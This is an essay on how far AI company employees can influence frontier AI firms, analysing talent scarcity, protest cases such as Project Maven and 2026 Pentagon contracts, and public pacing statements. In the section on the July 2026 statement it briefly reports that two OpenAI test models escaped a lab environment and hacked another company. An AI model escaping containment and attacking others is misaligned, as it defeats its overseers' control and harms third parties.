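# AI researchers and company employees as a source of governance over advanced AI

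## Why scarce talent might give AI researchers power, and what could remove it

Since the mid-2010s, AI researchers and engineers have tried to influence how companies and governments develop and use AI. Many of the most sought-after ones work for frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable models. The researchers hold no public office, and executives decide what these companies build and whom they sell it to. Whatever power the researchers have comes from their expertise, what they know about their employers, and how hard it would be to do without them.

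AI researchers and company employees can use their power in three ways. They can set norms by publicly signing principles, warnings and demands, as several thousand did with the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. They can bargain with an employer, as Google staff did in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. They can also disclose danger or wrongdoing to a regulator or the press, and whistleblower law protects some of these disclosures.

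Members of an organisation who object to what it does can bargain by leaving or by staying and complaining, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When leaving is easy, people are less likely to complain, but managers have a reason to listen to those who do.

### The argument from scarcity

The case for researcher power is that few people can do the work and companies compete to hire them. A researcher who leaves usually takes their know-how to a rival, so the old employer loses their skills and its competitor gains them. On this argument, executives have to heed what researchers want, even on matters unrelated to pay. Researchers therefore have leverage, which is the ability to change an employer's decision because the employer would lose something it values by refusing.

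*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) is an early academic statement of this argument. It opens with advice from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, that researchers should "vote with their feet" because they are in short supply. The paper then applies five factors from labour economics. Three favoured AI staff: their employers sold services that needed constant upkeep, mostly to consumers who might take offence; replacements were hard to find; and demand for talent exceeded supply. Staff also seemed fairly willing to act together. The structure of bargaining favoured the employers, because few tech workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

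Belfield cites estimates of the worldwide AI talent pool that range from 22,400 to 300,000 people, but far fewer can lead the training of a frontier model. A headhunter quoted in the Chinese business outlet 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* puts that number at about 200 for the whole of China. According to the same article, losing researchers harms a company because they take with them what they call the recipe, meaning how large to make the model, how to mix the data, and which training routes failed. Little of this is in patents or papers. Zhou Chang, who had worked at Alibaba on models that handle images as well as text, moved to ByteDance in 2024, and ByteDance soon made a breakthrough in that area.

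Recruiting since 2025 fits the second and third steps well. In July 2025 Meta began a hiring campaign with packages worth up to $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Meta took at least ten people from OpenAI, but none of the ten had an offer of that size, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Researchers were still changing companies a year later. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left it for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), and several of Meta's expensive recruits had already gone elsewhere.

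The fourth step, from scarcity to influence over policy, has less support. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports an unnamed OpenAI investor's view that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep top researchers. An investor has reason to know what worries the company, but this is one person's opinion. High pay shows that researchers can bargain for money, but it doesn't by itself prove that they can influence policy.

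### When a company gives way

A simple condition makes the fourth step easier to examine. Suppose n members of staff threaten to leave over a decision. Each has a probability p of really going, each departure would cost the company c, and the decision is worth V to the company. An employer that cares only about money concedes when

p × n × c > V

The left side is the expected cost of holding firm. The numbers below are illustrative, for a disputed contract worth $250 million.

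| Case | n | p | c | Expected cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.2 | $20 million | $400 million | Company concedes |
| Staff easier to replace | 100 | 0.2 | $5 million | $100 million | Threat fails |
| Staff less willing to go | 100 | 0.05 | $20 million | $100 million | Threat fails |

The probability p should cover only departures that the decision would cause, because researchers also leave for other reasons. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures cited in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. With that much ordinary turnover, executives might barely notice twenty resignations over a contract. Executives also act on their own estimate of p, so they may give in to a bluff or ignore a sincere threat.

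Pay gives a rough floor for c, since a company would not knowingly pay people more than it would lose without them. A package of $300 million over four years implies a value of at least $75 million a year. Average spending per employee is much lower. In *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, Kabir (2026) calculates from the company's filings that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month, which is about $1.3 million a year. With c at that level, the threat from the hundred staff in the example is worth about $26 million, a tenth of the contract, and nearly a thousand of them would have to join in to match it. On these assumptions, a few elite researchers can have more leverage than a petition signed by many employees.

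Multiplying the loss per departure by the number of departures understates the loss when many people leave at once. At $20 million each, the loss of all 5,300 Anthropic employees would come to $106 billion. But Kabir mentions a possible stock-market valuation of $1.5 trillion, and most of that would presumably be lost if all the staff left. Multiplication also understates the loss, on a smaller scale, when a whole team leaves, because the people who might have trained the replacements are gone too.

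### Reasons the threat might fail

A researcher who objects to a military contract gains little by moving to another company that has signed one, so p in the formula is lower if every rival accepts the same work. But rivals differ. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Researchers at other companies who shared that objection had at least one place to move.

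The objection is much stronger when staff want their company to slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's position as being that it will undertake pacing (a deliberate slowing or timing of AI development) only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. If executives believe that, V rises from the price of a contract to most of the company's value, and almost no credible number of resignations would outweigh it. Staff at several companies could change this calculation by acting together, because each employer would then lose less ground by agreeing, but this would be much harder to organise than a protest in one office.

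Unvested shares are a more personal obstacle. Companies pay much of a researcher's compensation in stock that vests over time, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested part. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that $1.1 billion of Anthropic's staff costs for the third quarter was equity. Someone waiting for a stock-market listing has an even stronger reason to stay. However, Meta's offers in 2025 included compensation for the equity that recruits gave up, and Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks of elite researchers. Kabir mentions a recruit who left Meta after one year despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. So unvested shares mainly hold people whom no rival wants enough to buy out. They also discourage moves to a university or a charity, which almost certainly won't cover the forfeited stock, whereas a rival may.

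Researchers are also tempted to let others act. Everyone who dislikes the contract benefits if the company drops it, but only those who resign give up their jobs. In the example, twelve departures cost the company $240 million and thirteen cost $260 million, so one more resignation changes its decision only if exactly twelve colleagues also leave. If each of the other 99 leaves independently with probability p = 0.2, the chance of that is about 1.4%. A researcher who reasons this way stays, and if everyone does, p falls toward zero. The usual remedy is a conditional pledge, in which each person promises to leave only if enough others promise too.

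Some AI workers have still left on principle. Belfield cites a small survey of British tech workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. This is the closest thing to a measurement of p, but it covers whole careers rather than a single decision.

An employer can also pay staff to stay if that is cheaper than conceding. Paying each of the hundred staff $1 million would cost $100 million, less than half the value of the contract. Anthropic could afford payments on that scale. Its staff costs were 15% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to 杨, and *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts its computing commitments at $637 billion. Money works less well on people who sincerely object, which may be one reason the motives of new recruits matter. A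 source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried that some come for the pay and not the mission.

Layoffs weaken staff through both p and c. People who fear for their jobs are slower to threaten to quit, and a company can replace a leaver more cheaply when other firms have just dismissed similar people. The clearest recent evidence comes from China. Wei Xiaokang, a former head of recruiting at ByteDance and Meituan, argues in 凤凰网's *前字节、美团招聘负责人：给顶尖大模型人才开1亿元年薪“不贵”* (2026) that the country now has more top people in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, than it has jobs for. Wei expects at most seven or eight Chinese companies to still be competing in 2027, and says the big internet firms will not rebuild their headcount after the current layoffs. Some graduates with papers at leading conferences struggle to get an interview.

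This is consistent with the headhunter's list of 200 irreplaceable people, because 200 people who would be scarce if a hundred companies wanted them are plentiful when only eight do. Even so, people with established reputations could still change employers in a market that had closed to newcomers. More than 100 senior staff left China's largest internet companies within a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), and about 30 of the nearly 70 specialists who left ByteDance's main model team went to Tencent.

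### If AI does the research

Belfield foresaw that a growing supply of graduates and a shift from research towards routine implementation might erode researchers' leverage. Belfield did not consider automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of the people who build them. By 2026 this had become the most serious threat to the scarcity argument. In a passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic told prospective investors that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and "increasingly perform our research", including safety research. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that fully automating AI development is the core of the business plan. OpenAI is recruiting for the same goal, and Axios relays a report that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, was returning to OpenAI to work on it.

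The trend is fairly clear, although "increasingly" gives no measure of its size, and writing code is a different job from deciding which experiments deserve computing power. Some researchers told Axios that they see a narrowing window in which their expertise commands a premium. In the formula, automation mostly affects c. A company loses less when someone leaves if it can hand their project to AI systems, and the fall from $20 million to $5 million in the table is enough to make a threat fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

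Wei argues the opposite about those at the very top, saying that AI widens the gap in economic value between the best people and everyone else. Training a leading model can cost tens of billions of yuan, so a team that makes better choices is cheap at almost any salary, and a researcher who directs a thousand AI agents can waste or save far more than one who directs five junior colleagues. But 宁 argues that buyers pay a premium for whoever stands at the current bottleneck, and that a person loses this premium when the bottleneck moves, even if they are as able as before. Judgement about research may be the bottleneck today, but it may not remain one.

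Suppose Wei is right and automation shrinks the group that matters from 100 people to ten. For the threat to keep its value of $400 million at the same p, each of the ten would have to be worth $200 million to the company. Ten people can coordinate more easily than 100, which eases the problem of waiting for others. But management can also try to win them over one at a time, or choose people who already agree with company strategy. If the ten decide independently, there is about a one-in-nine chance that none of them leaves. The other ninety would have little influence if they dissented, however much they knew about the risks.

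Formal rights would not depend on how hard employees are to replace, so employees might try to win some while replacing them is still difficult. For example, under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), staff other than the co-founders will receive Class E shares, which carry votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads this structure as allowing employees and founders together to overrule the independent trust that appoints most of the board. But a single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder questions, so employees cannot outvote them there.

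### Limits of the theory

Nobody outside a company observes p or V, and even its executives are guessing. Anyone can therefore make the condition fit any outcome afterwards, for example by assuming that the threat must have been large enough if the company gave way. The condition also has no term for what researchers want. They can use their scarcity to demand more computing power or a larger grant of shares as well as safety testing, and Axios found that top researchers care a great deal about computing power and influence over what gets built. The condition can account for a government that can punish the company for conceding only by adding to V, and that addition could outweigh everything else.

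The theory cannot show why a company changed course, either. Employees say they helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it. A company spokesperson told Curi that OpenAI bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the companies cite public backlash, safety incidents and a wish to shape rules that were coming anyway. Each of these explanations would lead to the same concession, so telling them apart takes evidence of who threatened what and when in particular disputes, and what management did next.

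## What disputes inside AI companies show about employee power

The best-known victory for AI employees is the 2018 campaign against Project Maven at Google. Employees have since won some disputes and lost others, and the number of protesters has been a poor predictor of the outcome.

### Project Maven, 2018

In September 2017 Google won a Pentagon contract to build software that would label buildings and other objects in drone footage, to help Air Force analysts identify targets. The company kept the work quiet until The Intercept and Gizmodo revealed it in March 2018. Roughly 4,000 employees, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, then signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and nearly a dozen resigned. More than 700 academics signed a letter of their own. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company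 would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019.

The employees got less than they asked for. They wanted Google to cancel the contract and give up "warfare technology" altogether, but Google worked on the project until the contract expired and did not rule out other military AI work. Another company then took over the project, and The Intercept reported in 2019 that a Google executive had told staff this company would run part of it on ordinary Google Cloud servers.

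The more the contract was worth to Google, the more impressive the employees' victory was. Google told employees that it was worth only $9 million, but executives expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Withdrawing was easier because Google could let the contract expire instead of breaking it. Press coverage and the academics' letter also threatened the company's reputation, which added to the pressure from the resignations.

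Google also published AI principles that year, listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons designed to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Turner (2026), a research scientist who campaigned against Google's later Pentagon contract, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. But employees had no say over whether the principles stayed in force. On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis co-authored a post announcing a new version without the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance.

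The Maven dispute had a longer effect on the Pentagon. Some officials there were still reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had dropped the project, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes.

### OpenAI's staff revolt, 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

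The threat was unusually believable because nearly everyone had signed and Microsoft had said it would hire all of them, so nobody had to fear leaving alone. However, Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and many employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

The mass threat to resign at OpenAI is the clearest case of such a threat succeeding, but it is a poor precedent for a campaign about safety. The staff demanded the return of their chief executive, and most senior managers supported them. They also weakened the board, which was the only body that could dismiss him and had a legal duty to put OpenAI's mission before its profits.

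### Google's classified Pentagon contract, 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked. One researcher put the later total at around 1,000. At least 20 of the signatories were directors or vice-presidents. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

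The contract says Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, concluded that Google would even have to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful government uses.

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
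|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | Close to 600, later about 1,000 |
| What staff asked for | Cancel a contract that was due to expire | Refuse a new contract |
| Rivals | No common set of terms | OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms |
| Internal communication | Open mailing lists and an internal social network | Google had closed many of the lists and the network |
| Job market | Strong demand for staff | Layoffs across the industry |
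| Cost of refusing | Lost revenue | Lost revenue and possible government retaliation |
| Outcome | Google let the contract lapse | Google signed and has not reversed its decision |

Google's parent company had roughly doubled its workforce in the meantime, so the share of staff who signed fell even more than the number of signatures. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blames the closure of internal forums, which made organising harder. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Google's workers could still organise on the scale they had over Maven. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition for protection against layoffs with 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Many workers may not have known about the Pentagon deal, because Google never clearly told them, or may have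 cared more about their jobs.

Laura Nolan also thinks layoffs have made tech workers easier to ignore. That may be true of Google as a whole, but it is less convincing for DeepMind, Google's main AI research unit. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article whose sources are mostly union supporters, reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries a good deal about people leaving.

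The rivals' contracts made it easier for Google to argue that it was doing nothing unusual. Google could also see the risk of refusing, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. Google had many other government contracts and faced antitrust cases, so it had far more at stake than this one contract. This seems the most important difference from 2018.

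Turner tried a different strategy, reasoning that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but might listen to ten people it could hardly replace, or even to one. Turner focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a Gemini leader, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. In March, Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, and the New York Times reported that the Google signatures on it added to some officials' doubts about Google. The protest may therefore have slowed the deal by worrying the customer.

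Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body. Hassabis referred it to senior policy staff, who never sent Turner an assessment. Turner infers from the weak final terms that Dean never threatened to leave. If so, the case suggests that the people with the most leverage may be unwilling to use it, though we can't tell from it whether such a threat would have worked. Dean had left Google by August, and Turner knows of no public evidence that the contract was the reason.

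Others did resign over military work, including a Google director in June, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026), and the DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch in October, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026). *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, left the same month over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

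These employees left one at a time, after Google had signed the contract, and their departures did not change it. Liguori won a smaller concession by publicising a clause that barred DeepMind staff for life from criticising the company. Steinhorn reports that Google now plans to amend the clause, which would hurt Google far less than a dispute with the Pentagon would.

### The union drive at DeepMind

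In May 2026 staff at DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They want Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. The CWU said that 98% of its members at DeepMind had backed the bid, but there had been no vote of all staff (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The campaign also planned "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini.

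Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks did not produce an agreement. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google says it has acted in good faith throughout. The ballot, which would cover between 1,000 and 1,200 people, had not taken place by the start of December.

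A union would make it easier for staff to act together, and Google would have a legal duty to negotiate with it even if individual members became easy to replace. But that duty may not cover the issues that prompted the campaign. DeepMind's management argues that staff can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law partly supports this, because compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to include more. The unions could therefore win the ballot and still have no right to negotiate about military contracts. They would then have to threaten a strike or persuade Google to widen the talks.

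### OpenAI's concessions, 2026

OpenAI announced its own classified Pentagon deal in February 2026, on the day of the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to drop its restrictions. OpenAI had publicly supported those restrictions, and many of its employees objected to the deal. At least one senior employee resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

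OpenAI made only a partial concession, since it kept the contract. Bullock thought the published terms gave some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, which Google's contract lacked, but OpenAI had released only a small part of the text. Because of the boycott, it is hard to credit the concession to staff alone. Google's deal attracted less public attention, and Google made no comparable concession. This suggests that employees are more likely to win concessions when customers are angry about the same thing, although two companies are too few to establish it.

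The second concession concerned a political donation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, and had paid half of it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a blog post about the company's views on AI policy. Some researchers openly criticised the group. By the end of September Brockman had dropped his plan to pay the remaining $25 million. The next day, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

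Lovely draws on internal Slack messages and credits the employees with forcing Brockman's decision. Messages written at the time are better evidence than later recollections, but they show what staff demanded more easily than why Brockman agreed. He may have come to doubt the group on his own. Public hostility to AI was also growing before the November elections, which made the donation a political liability. OpenAI says its policy changes follow from what its models can do, but that explanation fits its support for new state laws better than a decision about one executive's donation.

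The employees' account gets some support from a critic of the result. A source close to the Trump administration, who had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers, told Curi that they had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. Even if the staff did change Brockman's mind, their request was easy to grant, because cancelling the payment saved OpenAI $25 million without hurting its products or revenue.

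### The dispute over training, November 2026

By November some employees were asking for much more. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes internal debates at the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees wanted to keep those models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

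These two demands would have very different effects. A company that keeps a model internal can still use it for research, including on the next model. An Anthropic spokesperson made a related point, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Stopping training would address that problem, but the company would fall behind its rivals unless they stopped too.

OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither credited pressure from staff. After Anthropic's stock-market listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. But both companies have continued to train more powerful models (Wright 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*).

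Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common these views are at companies with thousands of employees, and some of the sources work elsewhere. Mills did not report a joint demand or a threat to resign, so the companies have faced complaints about training but not yet a collective threat like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

### What a few public cases can prove

OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that employees can reverse a decision by threatening to leave, and Google's contract showed that 1,000 signatures are not always enough. But a handful of cases cannot show how often employees succeed, because reporters hear about only some disputes. If a respected researcher privately talks an executive out of a project, there may be no petition and no story. Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review, and outsiders don't know how many similar decisions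 go unreported. Employees who complain, get nowhere and give up are just as hard to count. Nobody knows whether the unreported successes outnumber the unreported failures, so the public record could understate or overstate employee power.

The people involved also have reasons to give accounts that favour themselves. Organisers want colleagues to believe that protest works, while executives prefer to say they changed their minds on the merits. Records of what executives expected to lose would help show whether protest influenced their decisions, but companies rarely publish them.

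These disputes also did not include the most important test of employee power, which is a large group of hard-to-replace researchers jointly threatening to leave over a safety demand.

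## What researchers' principles and public warnings have changed

Researchers have made no such threat, but thousands of them have signed public statements about the dangers of AI. Signing requires far less sacrifice than resigning. The statements are not legally binding, so they have an effect only if they persuade companies, governments or the public to act.

### The Asilomar AI Principles, 2017

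In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, brought more than 100 researchers, executives, lawyers and philosophers to a conference at Asilomar, California. Its staff had drafted a list of principles from earlier reports on AI and revised it after surveying the participants. Small groups reworded the principles at the conference, and the organisers kept only the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported in a final survey. About 1,800 AI and robotics researchers and 3,900 other people later signed the principles, including Demis Hassabis, Jeff Dean and research leaders at OpenAI and Facebook.

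The 90% threshold favoured principles that people could accept without agreeing on what the principles required. Under the principle on race avoidance, teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. The principle doesn't specify the standards or what a team should do if a rival refuses to cooperate. Another principle requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that rapidly improve or copy themselves, but each developer can decide what counts as strict.

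In August 2018 California's legislature unanimously endorsed the principles in a resolution. The resolution expressed an opinion and did not legally require companies to change anything.

The signatories' companies have since cooperated on some safety work while competing harder. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. But OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework lets it adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include a public announcement and a check that overall risk would not rise much. Even with these conditions, OpenAI could relax its rules because a rival cut corners, which the principle on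 racing was supposed to prevent.

### The extinction statement, 2023

In a one-sentence statement published in May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, called for the world to give reducing the risk of human extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people initially signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, many of their staff, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI.

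The statement's organisers left out any remedy so that people who disagreed about policy could still sign. In a letter published two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands signed it, but no leading company paused. The later statement was much easier for executives to sign because it contained no specific demands.

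Governments responded to the 2023 warnings. Eight days after the statement, Britain announced the first global summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models. The statement's most direct traceable effect came in September, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in full in her annual address.

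The rest of the response is harder to attribute to the statement, because Britain's prime minister had discussed existential threats with the three chief executives six days before it came out, and the success of ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject. Some of it was also short-lived. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

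Critics called the warnings marketing. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued that large companies were stoking fear of extinction to win rules that would burden smaller and open-source competitors. Warning that a product might end the world can also make it seem more impressive to investors. But many signatories had nothing to sell, and Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely. The criticism is harder to dismiss for the executives, who may have been sincere and still have seen a commercial advantage. OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Sam Altman was publicly calling for regulation.

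### Pacing the Frontier, 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published the next major statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company. The employees asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By the next day, the statement had 1,171 signatories.

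*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the staff wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI development if systems began to improve faster than people could understand or control them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that competition stops any one company or country from slowing alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together.

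Company leaders signed the statement too, so it should not be read as a protest by staff against management. Dario Amodei signed as Anthropic's chief executive, alongside the company's chief science officer and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Altman said in a podcast interview that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment.

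Executives had good reason to sign, because a limit on every company would hurt each of them much less than slowing down alone. The statement is therefore weak evidence on whether staff can make an employer act against its own interests. Its signers also held quite different opinions. In comments published beside the signatures, John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved, while Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

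### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press (*'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

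Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

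Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and the timing of his departure supports him. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. His evidence about Anthropic's conduct is weaker, because he had worked there for only four months and told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead it to do so later. Hubinger's post is in some ways more informative, because he was describing the state of his own team's work while still employed.

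Days later Amodei published an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
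3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei took the essay's title phrase from the July statement and linked to it, so the employees' wording had clearly reached company policy. But the reasons he gave were AI's growing role in building new AI and the OpenAI hacking incident. He had also signed the statement, so it's hard to tell whether his staff persuaded him or he already agreed with them.

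### The government's answer

Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's proposal, but Trump rejected it. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reports that on 13 September he accused "negative forces" of predicting things that would not happen. The next day he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Trump also thought a slowdown would waste America's lead over China.

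Two weeks later Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to adopt internal safety controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and set up board committees to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

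The accord was a change of tone from a president who had just called the danger a hoax. The researchers were only one source of pressure, since the White House held the meeting to address public fears about AI, and local opposition to data centres was also growing. The measures check how companies build AI, not how fast they build it. The closest the government came to the international effort that employees had requested was an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

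### What the companies did about speed

As Wright observes, companies can slow down without the president's permission, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept training more powerful models. Amodei had never promised to stop. In September he wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and in the November essay he called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

On 30 November Anthropic agreed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building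 AI* (2026).

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog. If six more generations of models remain once self-improvement takes off, as he supposes, a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days in total. The legal proposal would add 360 to 540 days, which is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

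Anthropic's voluntary limit is therefore a small part of what its chief executive thinks would be useful. Investors don't seem to have expected it to cost the company much. Parekh notes that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day.

### What surveys of researchers add

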